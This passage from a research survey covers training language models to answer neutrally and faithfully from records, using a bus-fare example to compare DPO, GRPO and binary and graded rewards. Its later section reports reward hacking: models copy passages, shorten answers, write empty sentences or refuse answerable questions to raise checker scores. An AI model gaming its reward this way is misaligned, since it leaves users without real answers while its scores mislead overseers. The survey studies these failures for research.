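2. The records do not state which of them matter to the user.
3. The model must therefore choose by a standard of importance that comes from outside the records.
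4. Any such standard is a value judgement that somebody could reasonably reject.
5. An answer that rests on a judgement the records do not establish is editorial.
6. So every answer short of the whole database is editorial, and no training can produce a neutral one.

Printing the whole database would not help either, because somebody chose what to record in it.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Premise 4 is too strong, because the question often supplies the standard. If a user asks what the fare is now, Record 1 is enough to answer the question, and nobody could reasonably object that Record 4 is missing. But when a user asks whether the cut "worked", the premise holds. Even Answer A leaves out the authority's praise, which a supporter of the cut could object to.

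The best reply is to dispute premise 5, which treats editorialising as all or nothing. Even if every answer carries some slant, answers A and D can still be compared, because anyone who wants to know what the cut did needs the figure from the neighbouring city, whether they support the cut or oppose it.

Forethought suggests "flip tests", which swap the organisation or ideology attached to a position in otherwise identical scenarios to look for a systematic skew. A similar test on the bus records would change only Record 3, so that trips in the neighbouring city rose 1% instead of 5%, which makes the fare cut look good. If the model mentioned the neighbouring city in 90 of 100 answers when the figure was 1%, but in 40 of 100 when it was 5%, the gap of 50 percentage points would be evidence of a slant in favour of the cut. This test doesn't require anyone to specify what a perfectly neutral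 answer would contain.

That reply is incomplete. Consistency cannot replace a standard of relevance, because a model that never mentions the neighbour has a gap of zero and gives Answer D every time. Slants on different matters also have no common scale, so it is unclear whether leaving out the city's lost revenue is worse than leaving out the passengers' savings. And somebody has to choose what to flip; a test that swaps only left and right would miss a slant towards the company that owns the database. The objection does not prove that training is pointless, but it does show that whoever writes the test makes some of the judgements that the model is supposed to avoid.

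### Requests that strain the definition

Suppose the user asks, "Do you think the fare cut was a good idea?" A bare "yes" would be a verdict that the records do not establish, even though the user's request makes it permissible under the Model Spec and the federal order. A service built on records might do better to answer that the cut failed if the aim was revenue and every passenger paid the full single fare. This conditional answer gives the user most of what an opinion would and makes the standard of judgement explicit.

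A model can answer a settled scientific question in its own voice without editorialising, as long as the records establish the answer. If the database contains an astronomy textbook and a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model can say "No". Answering "Many scientists believe that the Earth is round" would be a mistake, since it presents a fact as an opinion. The model should be neutral only on questions the records leave open, so training should not teach it to avoid firm statements in general.

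Expert appraisal is the hardest of the three. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge needs to close, and the database holds an inspection report of a 3 mm crack and a manual that requires closure above 2 mm. "Yes, under the manual's limit" is a supported conclusion because the standard is also in the records. If the manual is missing, the model must either name a standard from elsewhere or say that the records are not enough to decide. But many expert judgements, such as whether a short story is any good, cannot be established from any record, and a model trained hard against verdicts will be of little use to someone who wants one. Such a verdict is still correctly classed as editorialising, but whether to train against it depends on what the service is for.

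### How well models apply Wikipedia's rules

Ashkinaze's group tested whether models could follow the neutrality policy when given its text. The paper is dated 2026, but the strongest model in it is a GPT-4 preview from January 2024, so the numbers are out of date, though the errors are still instructive.

The material came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which other researchers had built from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019. The corpus pairs each passage that an editor changed for neutrality with the editor's rewrite. In the detection test, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium labelled 300 passages as biased or neutral, half of them originals and half rewrites. Each model received a minimal definition, Wikipedia's rules, or those rules plus a description of the relevant kinds of bias, each with and without ten labelled examples. Of the 5,400 attempts, 5,358 produced a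 usable label.

The models averaged 58% accuracy at labelling passages biased or neutral, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 did best when given Wikipedia's rules and no examples, reaching 63% in the main results (the abstract gives 64%). Supplying the rules made no statistically significant difference for any model. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased (83%), while Mistral-Medium leaned towards calling them neutral.

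One of GPT-4's errors was to confuse reporting an opinion with stating one. It marked as biased a passage reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, explaining that the word was an opinion stated as a fact. But the passage attributed the word to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's rules require. A grader that repeated this error would penalise "the transport authority calls the cut a bold success", and a model trained on its scores would learn to drop all attributed opinions.

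Some of the low accuracy may come from the labels. A passage counts as neutral because an editor rewrote it, but editors miss things. In one case, the editor left in the word "gimmick" and GPT-4 removed it. The task is also hard for people. In an older study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time.

GPT-4 did better when given passages already known to be biased and asked only to fix them. The researchers had it rewrite 200 passages under four sets of instructions. On average, it removed 79% of the words that the Wikipedia editor had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editor had also removed. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editor's 4, not counting common words like "the". Editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed. When it was told to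 change only what was necessary, without first writing a critique, 47% of its removals matched the editor's, but it made only 67% of the editor's removals.

The additions are worrying in a system that answers from records, because every new word could introduce an unsupported claim. In one case, the original text stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is even more confident. One of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat", and another used "provides services", which avoids endorsing the treatment by omitting the claim. Ashkinaze's group thought GPT-4 had arguably followed the policy better than the editor in this case.

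Ordinary readers liked GPT-4's heavier editing. When 147 American crowdworkers compared pairs of rewrites without knowing who had written them, they judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and also tended to find it more fluent. Some of them may have judged it more neutral because it read more smoothly, since GPT-4 had also tidied grammar and style. Preference pairs collected from such readers are therefore likely to reflect a different kind of neutrality from the one Wikipedia's editors practise.

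*WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) later added Portuguese and Vietnamese sentence pairs and whole English paragraphs to the corpus. The study had models neutralise biased passages but measured whether detection software could recognise the text as machine-written, so the results do not show whether newer models judge neutrality any better. The original corpus also covers only biased language, which a reader can spot without outside information. Testing for Answer D would require a different dataset that keeps the records beside each answer and marks the ones a fair answer needs.

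## Training a model to prefer supported answers

Checking a figure against a record is easier to automate than judging whether a sentence is neutral. Most training research has therefore aimed to make answers supported or true and has not addressed editorialising.

In many of the experiments, only the checker that scores the answers has access to any records. This training can teach a model which of its memorised claims are safe to state, but it gives the model no practice in using a database.

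### Fine-tuning on supported answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the obvious method, training a model to imitate well-supported answers, can make it less truthful. The researchers had Llama 2 7B, an early open model from Meta, write biographies. The pre-trained model got 55.4% of its claims right when its input included retrieved passages and 39.1% when it didn't, so the biographies written with passages seemed ideal for training.

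One experiment fine-tuned a model on biographies of 500 people and tested it on a set of 183. After learning to imitate biographies it had written unaided, the model got 37.9% of its claims right. After learning to imitate better biographies, written with retrieval, it got 35.7% right. Training it on preference pairs that ranked a retrieval-backed biography above an unaided one lowered accuracy to 23.5%, with an average of 34.9 errors per biography.

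Lin's group thinks the likely cause is that the retrieval-backed biographies contain facts the model never learned. The training examples paired each request with a biography but left out the passages. In the same way, a model might be trained on the question "Did the bus-fare cut work?" and the answer "Trips rose 6%", without the records. It can't derive the 6% from its input or its weights, so the most it can learn for the next city is to give a percentage.

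When the records are in the input, the model can find the 6% there, so the problem should mostly disappear. The gain in precision from fine-tuning PIC-LM, which had the statements in its input, is consistent with this.

FLAME is a method for training models to answer more accurately from memory. A model first sorts requests into those that need facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. The pre-trained model writes the example answers for factual requests, and people write the rest. The model then trains on preference pairs made from its own answers. In some pairs the preferred answer is chosen for following instructions, and in others for accuracy. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy on biographies was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for the usual training process.

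The usual preference training, which rewards only helpfulness, made biographies longer, adding on average 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones.

### Preference pairs from checker scores

The accuracy pairs in FLAME follow a recipe from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It needs no human labels:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, ten in the case of biographies.
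2. FActScore, with Wikipedia as its source, gives each answer a score.
3. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores form a preference pair, with the higher score marked as better.

Ten answers about each person give 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set give up to 12,960 pairs. For comparison, an earlier project paid human checkers about $2,000 to check 505 biographies.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, then trains the model on these pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

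loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the better answer (the winner) and *y_l* the worse one (the loser).
- *π_θ(y | x)* is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The *θ* stands for its weights.
- *π_ref(y | x)* is the same probability under the starting model, whose weights stay fixed.
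- *log* is the natural logarithm. The log of each ratio is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
- *β* is a positive number that sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. A higher value holds it closer.
- *σ* turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1, using 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*).

If Answer A is the winner and Answer B the loser, both ratios are 1 before training and both logs are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference between the logs becomes log 4, or 1.386. With *β* at 0.1, σ gives 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626.

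The loss would also be 0.626 if the probability of A fell to half its starting value and the probability of B fell to an eighth of its own. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, but this doesn't guarantee that the better answer becomes more likely than it was before training.

What the model learns also depends on the checker that made the pairs. The strict checker described earlier scores Answer D above Answer A, so training on its pairs would push the model towards the misleading answer.

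Tian's group got large gains on the topics it trained the model on. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with 13.5 correct and 6.5 incorrect claims on average. After DPO, the averages were 19.3 and 2.8, and the correct share rose from 68.7% to 88.0%. On medical questions, the correct share rose from 62.7% to 80.9%.

The effect on other topics was much smaller. Training the chat version of Llama 2 on medical questions raised its accuracy on biographies from 77.4% to 79.6%, and training it on biographies raised its accuracy on medical questions from 61.9% to 63.5%. These gains are weak evidence of a general disposition to prefer supported answers.

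Only the checker had access to Wikipedia, and the model wrote from memory. The researchers also tried a version with no reference text. For each claim, they sampled 20 answers to the underlying question from a model and scored the claim by how often the answers agreed. This version reached 78.3% on biographies and 70.6% on medical questions. Because it used no records, at least some of the benefit of this kind of training must come from making models stick to claims they give consistently.

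Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, combined such pairs with the lesson from FLAME. Their checker, FENCE, explains why a claim fails, and they use the explanation to revise the model's own draft. Before each revision, they ask the model whether the claim is factual, without showing it any sources. If it answers "unknown", they delete the claim. Otherwise, the model corrects it. This keeps facts the model hasn't learned out of the training examples.

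Fine-tuning and DPO on the revised drafts raised the share of correct claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies from 51.0% to 65.4%. Tian's method reached 58.5% in the same test, or 60.9% when it used FENCE as its checker, so a better checker accounts for about a third of the gap between the two methods. Deleting unknown facts contributed little, since the share was still 64.4% when the model corrected every false claim instead. Xie's group also trained the model to answer without documents, and it learned to refuse more often when asked about obscure people.

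### A reward model that reads the document

Naseem and colleagues do show the model its source. Their reward model returns a single number, *r*, for each response. For two responses *x* and *y*, the probability that *x* is better is:

p(x ≻ y) = exp(r_x) / (exp(r_x) + exp(r_y))

If Answer A scores 2 and Answer B scores 0, the probability that A is better is *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probabilities to the responses marked as better. DPO uses the same formula but replaces the score *r* with the log ratios from its own loss.

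Most of the 2.5 million training examples came from existing datasets in which people had marked whether one text supports another. With Record 2 as the source, "Trips rose 6%" would beat "Trips rose 9%". The researchers generated the rest in three ways:

- They swapped the questions about a document, so that the losing response was faithful to the document but answered something else.
- They had a stronger and a weaker model answer the same question and counted the stronger model's response as better.
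- They sampled deliberately erratic responses and used those that existing checkers rated as unfaithful as losers.

They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, using prompts that included the documents. GPT-4 judged the results on 300 examples. The version whose reward model had also learned from the stronger-against-weaker pairs beat the version without any generated pairs by 62% to 23%. It also beat versions trained with a pure faithfulness checker and with a general helpfulness reward by 7 to 9 percentage points.

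GPT-4's preference may have had little to do with grounding. On TRUE, a benchmark for spotting unfaithful text, the reward model behind the version it preferred scored 80.7, the lowest of the five variants, while the one trained without generated pairs scored 83.1. Naseem's group suggests that the stronger-against-weaker pairs taught general quality more than faithfulness. The set-up still suits a database, because the model is trained with the source in its input.

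### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a very simple reward. They call it *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, or Binary RAR, and tested it on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two open reasoning models from Alibaba. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 selects requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, keeping those whose answers contain checkable facts.
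2. The researchers search Google using the answer stored in the collection and save up to ten web pages for each request. They discard requests with fewer than three pages.
3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request, without seeing the pages.
4. For each answer, a search based on matching words picks the eight most relevant chunks from the saved pages.
5. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, the whole answer and the chunks. It gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

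Saving the pages in advance avoids a web search for every answer, and checking each answer as a whole avoids a separate check for every claim. These and other efficiencies made training two to four times as fast as with a claim-by-claim reward.

The paper defines a correct answer as one whose information is all supported, but its instructions tell the verifier to give a 1 even when some of the information is missing from the chunks, as long as nothing contradicts it. They also tell the verifier not to count omissions as errors. The claim that trips rose 6% "helped by a mild winter" would get full marks unless a saved page contradicted it. The pages also come from a search done for another answer, so they may not cover an unusual invented claim.

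The reward then goes into *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others the model wrote to the same request. The result of this comparison is the answer's *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards in the group) / standard deviation of all rewards in the group

Here *r_i* is the reward for answer *i*. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Training adjusts the weights to raise the following quantity, averaged over the words in each answer and then over the answers in the group:

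min( ρ A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL

- *ρ* is the probability of a word under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the answer.
- *clip* keeps *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* were 0.2, for example, making a word in a good answer more than 20% likelier would bring no further gain from that batch.
- *min* takes the smaller of the two products, so the limit never hides a change in the wrong direction.
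- *KL* is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and *β* sets its weight.

### The bus-fare answers under this reward

Suppose the model writes Answers A to E as one group, and the verifier checks them against all four records. Answer B contradicts Record 2 and gets 0. The other four contradict nothing and get 1. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantage is (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = +0.5 for A, C, D and E, and (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2 for B.

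The table also shows a graded reward, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. These scores hold if the checker accepts A's remark about the records and an answer without claims gets 0. Answer C gets full marks because the instructions Chen's group used for extracting claims exclude personal opinions, so "bold" and "paid off" would probably not be checked.

| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
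|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain and complete) | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.69 |
| B (wrong figure) | 0 | −2 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| C (opinionated) | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.69 |
| D (selective) | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.69 |
| E (empty) | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.89 |

The binary reward penalises the invented figure heavily, whereas the graded reward barely penalises it and penalises the empty answer most. Neither reward distinguishes the plain answer from the opinionated or selective ones. The binary reward also gives the empty answer the same score as the plain one.

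Further training on this question wouldn't help. Once the model stops writing answers like B, every answer in the group gets a reward of 1, which equals the group's mean, so the reward no longer changes the model. The model could keep writing answers like C and D indefinitely.

### What the KL penalty contributes

The KL penalty discourages a retreat to Answer E because the starting model rarely writes it in reply to a question it can answer. The effect is easiest to see in the ideal case, where training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty. The probability of each answer is then proportional to:

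π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the probabilities of answers with the same reward by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time, B 40%, C 20%, D 25% and E 5%. Chen's group set *β* to 0.001 for the 8B model, low enough to remove B almost entirely in the ideal case. B's 40% is then divided among the other answers in proportion to their starting probabilities, giving A 17%, C 33%, D 42% and E 8%.

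The penalty has kept the empty answer rare, but it has also kept C twice as common as A. A model that editorialised before training will keep doing so. The share of opinionated answers even rises, because they gain part of the probability that B lost. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the penalty pushes the model in the same direction.

In one comparison by Chen's group, a *β* of 0.001 was too low and the model began to give very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. The paper doesn't name the model, but it was presumably the 4B model, since the main experiments used 0.003 for that one. The researchers also stopped training whenever the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

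### Results on Qwen3-8B

The first four columns show hallucination rates, so lower is better. The rate is the percentage of wrong claims in long answers, and the percentage of wrong answers for short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answer over a reference model's.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | Long-form average | Short-form average | AlpacaEval |
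|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Graded reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The fall from 76.2 to 45.8 is for biographies only, although the paper's introduction presents it as the result for long-form writing. The average over both long-form tests fell from 61.9 to 37.5. On WildHallucination, which covers a wider range of subjects, the binary reward was only 0.3 points better than the graded one.

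The binary reward's clearest advantage is a smaller drop in the AlpacaEval score (last column). The score fell by 0.8 points with the binary reward, which the paper gives as a relative drop of 1.4%, and by 12.5 points, or 22.8%, with the graded reward. The binary reward also made the model more selective. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

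The trained model improved on short questions mostly by abstaining. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, it answered "I don't know" 55.2% of the time, and wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. Correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made both versions guess, the trained model was right 20.6% of the time and the original 20.2%, which suggests that training hadn't erased what it knew.

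This is useful, but it concerns the limits of the model's memory. An operator with a database needs a model that abstains when the *records* lack the answer, and it is an open question how far learning the first behaviour leads to the second.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Binary RAR as a baseline for their own method, and its results were mixed. They scored answers by F1, with recall based on the number of correct claims. Llama 3.1 8B's average score over five tests rose from 61.5 to 68.1. Qwen3-8B, the model Chen's group had success with, went from 65.6 to 65.8, and Qwen3-4B got slightly worse.

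The different measure probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. Chen's biographies kept nearly all their correct claims and lost most of the wrong ones, which should raise F1 as well. If 20 correct claims count as a complete biography, Chen's averages imply that F1 rose from about 35 to 51, but Luo's group measured 39.9 on biographies before training and 40.1 after. The two groups may have trained or checked the model differently. Until the cause is known, the 45.8 is best treated as one group's result.

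Luo's own method has the model label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and write the final answer from the reliable steps. To make the training examples, the researchers checked the steps against search results and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to match the results. After supervised training on these examples, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce five methods, including FLAME, none of which reproduced in full. FLAME's gain in accuracy held up, and the retrained model scored even higher on biographies than the original (54.2 against 47.9). But judges preferred its answers to those of the standard model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper, so the claim that FLAME does not make answers less helpful did not hold up.

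They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same four tests. Apart from two cases on long answers, no method improved significantly on the original model. Reinforcement learning did about as well as training on a fixed set of preferences, which conflicts with Chen's view that DPO's results are weak because its datasets are fixed. Changing the evidence source or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did.

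The study leaves out Binary RAR, so it doesn't refute Chen's results. Amatya and colleagues were also unable to test every method fully. They ran FactGRPO, one of the five, for only a tenth of the published number of steps, and its graded reward is much like the one in Chen's comparison. In all the common tests, the models answered without any documents. But the study does show that a gain on one group's test can easily disappear on another's.

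### Rewards for models that see the records

Some recent work puts the documents into the model's input and scores the answer against them. *GenProve* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to name the source of each sentence it writes. Every sentence carries labels that give a source document, a sentence within that document and how the written sentence relates to it: quotation, compression or inference. The reward compares the text and labels with those of a reference answer.

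For example, the reference would label "Trips grew faster than in the neighbouring city" as an inference from Records 2 and 3. If the model named only Record 2, its precision would be 100%, its recall 50% and its F1 67%, so naming Record 3 as well would raise its score. Binary RAR provides no such incentive. Because part of the reward depends on similarity to a reference text, a plainly written reference might also discourage phrases like "paid off". However, somebody has to supply a good reference answer for every training question.

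*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this for long answers by having the checker compare the model's claims with the supplied text when a training question comes with one, and with search results when it doesn't. One training run can therefore teach a model both to keep to a supplied document and to be careful about what it states from memory. In the paper, the model also began to write shorter answers to long-form questions.

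## Ways a model raises the reward without grounding better

A shorter answer contains fewer claims that can fail, so a model can raise its reward by writing less, without getting better at using the records. It can also raise it by copying the passages, writing sentences with almost no content or refusing to answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

| Shortcut | Example | Why a checker tends to accept it |
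|---|---|---|
| Copying | "The fare fell from 2.00 to 1.50." | It repeats Record 1 word for word. |
| Writing less | "Trips rose 6%." | Only one claim could fail. |
| Writing empty sentences | "The city cut its bus fares." | The question already implies it. |
| Refusing | "The records do not contain the answer." | It makes no claim about buses. |

Each of these sentences would be a good answer to some question, but it becomes a shortcut when training makes it more common only because it is safe.

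### Why copying pays

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, study a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. They count a sentence as *copied* if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as *authored* otherwise.

Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, of which *n_c* are copied and *n_a* authored. The checker accepts a share *s_c* of the copied sentences and a share *s_a* of the authored ones, so it accepts *n_c s_c* + *n_a s_a* sentences in all. Dividing by *n*, and writing *ρ* for the copied share *n_c*/*n*, gives the reward:

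R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, a model can raise its reward by copying more. When authored sentences pass at a rate *s_a* of 0.80, copied sentences pass at a rate *s_c* of 0.95, and the copied share *ρ* is 0.4, the reward is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. Raising *ρ* to 0.7 increases the reward to 0.905, although the authored sentences are no more reliable.

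Copied sentences do pass the checker more often. Pham's group sampled answers from four small open models before any training, and authored sentences failed 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the question set. The gap was similar in RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. There, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Picking the highest-scoring of eight sampled answers also favoured copying, so a system that uses such a checker to choose among drafts has the same bias without any training.

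### What the models learned to do

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, to raise this reward. They prompted it to answer "in your own words" and to say so if the passages lacked the answer. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. "Exact match" is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

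| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

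Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no authored sentence.

The KL penalty kept copying near its starting level, but refusals more than doubled. A heavier penalty would not solve this, because it would shrink the genuine improvements along with the shortcuts, as the earlier formula for the ideal case implies.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copied share from the reward, and the researchers set the multiple so that copying would no longer raise the reward. The model then refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. The reward still averaged 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported.

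Some of the refusals were plainly wrong. In a test on other questions, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B was asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, California does not tax winnings from its own lottery. The version trained with the KL penalty and the one trained with the copy penalty both replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

Llama 3.1 8B raised its reward in a different way under plain GRPO. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact match fell to 0.5.

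### Fewer claims per answer

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem with a stricter reward, which is 1 only if a judge model accepts every claim in the answer. After training, the share of fully supported answers from Xiaomi's reasoning model MiMo-7B rose from 35.0% to 82.3% on FACTS Grounding, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2.

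Part of the improvement is genuine, since the share of individual claims with support rose from 85.2% to 95.4%. But making fewer claims would have raised the score by itself. If 85.2% of claims were still supported and claims failed independently, cutting the number per answer from 14.2 to 6.2 would raise the share of error-free answers from about 10% to 37%. The test also counts an answer with no claims as correct.

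The researchers had expected thin answers and subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for them, but this penalty is a weak deterrent. Even with the full penalty, a thin answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8, so a full answer does better on average only if it passes more than 80% of the time.

They also tried two other incentives. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the starting model's, but this barely raised the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims directly. It made the answers longer, but on all three long-answer tests it gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

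In one experiment, a model learned to abstain only when the prompt told it to. Half of the training prompts told it to write "I don't know" when a question had no answer, and the other half did not. When the test prompts left out this instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a change to GRPO that they call *Authored-Sentence Credit*. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

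1. **Copying.** Less than half of its words lie in copied runs.
2. **Emptiness.** The checker does not accept the sentence when it sees only the question.
3. **Support.** The checker accepts the sentence when it sees the passages.

If *p* is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, the credit is 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5 for any *p* above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A *p* of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.26 and a *p* of 0.9 gives 0.85, so training favours sentences with a high *p*.

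The other change is to compare sentences instead of whole answers. GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it can reinforce a copied sentence because the rest of the answer is good. In the researchers' samples, GRPO would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the authored, informative and supported ones, excluding sentences whose probability it would have left unchanged. Authored-Sentence Credit pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and calculates each sentence's advantage from its own credit.

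Here are two invented answers to the bus question, assuming that the checker is certain about every sentence.

| Answer | Sentence | Type | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The fare fell from 2.00 to 1.50." | Copied | +1 | −0.82 |
| 1 | "The city cut its bus fares." | Empty | +1 | −0.82 |
| 1 | "Bus use grew faster than in the neighbouring city." | Authored, supported | +1 | +1.22 |
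| 2 | "Passengers took 6% more trips over the following year." | Authored, supported | −1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | "The cut won over drivers." | Unsupported | −1 | −0.82 |

Under GRPO, Answer 1 scores 1 and Answer 2 scores 0.5, so training would make the empty sentence more likely and the useful one about passengers less likely. With Authored-Sentence Credit, only the two useful sentences become more likely.

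Pham's group tested four models on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. At the median of these 20 combinations, a separate judge model rejected a 38% smaller share of authored sentences, and another checker, not used in training, found 46% more supported authored sentences in the answers. Qwen3.5-9B's average error rate fell from 4.65% to 2.87%, and it also copied and refused less often. The rival methods cut errors by 31% to 36% at the median, but they relied on a shortcut in 55 of their 60 results.

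Human checks support the improvement but suggest it is smaller than the judge model's labels showed. For each of 250 questions from a Reddit forum, annotators checked one authored sentence from Llama 3.1 8B before training and one from after. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported, a fall of about a quarter. The judge model's labels showed a 38% fall for the same model and set of questions. In a separate blind comparison of 75 pairs of whole answers, people preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, with 41 ties.

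Removing parts of the method for Qwen3.5-9B shows what each contributes:

- Without the copying test, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%.
- Without the emptiness test, the error rate on questions written by experts doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%, although it fell slightly on two other sets.
- With whole-answer advantages, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five sets.

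The ranking of the rival methods is less certain, because each had only one training run. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, found that changing the random seed affected the results more than changing the reward did. The improvement over the untrained models is more certain, because both Qwen models had two or three runs with Authored-Sentence Credit, and every run lowered the error rate on all five sets.

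### Problems for a fact database

Authored-Sentence Credit makes models refuse less often, even when they should refuse. The judge found that the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of the untrained models' refusals. The trained models answered most of those questions anyway, and their answers beat a refusal in only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. An operator who needs abstention would have to reward it separately, as Pham and colleagues also suggest.

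The copying test can also reject plain answers when records are short. Answer A from the bus example begins "Trips rose 6% in the year after the cut." Five of its nine words, "Trips rose 6% in the", also open Record 2, and its second sentence shares seven of its ten words with Record 3. Both sentences therefore count as copied and earn no credit. Answer C, "The bold cut paid off, with trips up 6%", contains no copied run, so it would earn credit if the checker didn't reject the opinion. Short records leave few other ways to state a figure, so the copying test would need adjusting before being used with a terse database.

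The three tests also don't measure relevance. In the lottery example, the model trained with Authored-Sentence Credit answered correctly, then added a sentence about how winners can take their jackpot. The passage supports that sentence, but the user had asked about tax.

### When copying is what the reader needs

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy more from the source. Rewording a passage can introduce errors, while a reader can confirm an exact quotation by searching for it, without relying on a checker's judgement.

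A model produced high-copying answers by putting the relevant sentences in a sensible order, joining them with short transitions, or revising a draft until it passed a reviewer model's checks for copying, support, relevance and fluency. Models were then trained with DPO to prefer the best of these answers to more freely written ones. The process started from only 365 questions with passages.

The main test, part of a benchmark called FaithEval, gives the model passages containing false statements and counts an answer as correct if it agrees with those statements. The trained Llama 3 8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. Across three models, the lead ranged from 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points.

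These leads probably overstate what copying contributes. The training data included 241 other examples from FaithEval. When the researchers knew the right conclusion, they also added it to the winning answer and added wrong conclusions to some of the losing ones, so the model learned from those labels too. On ConFiQA, another test with false passages, Llama 3 8B scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best rival that had not trained on that test.

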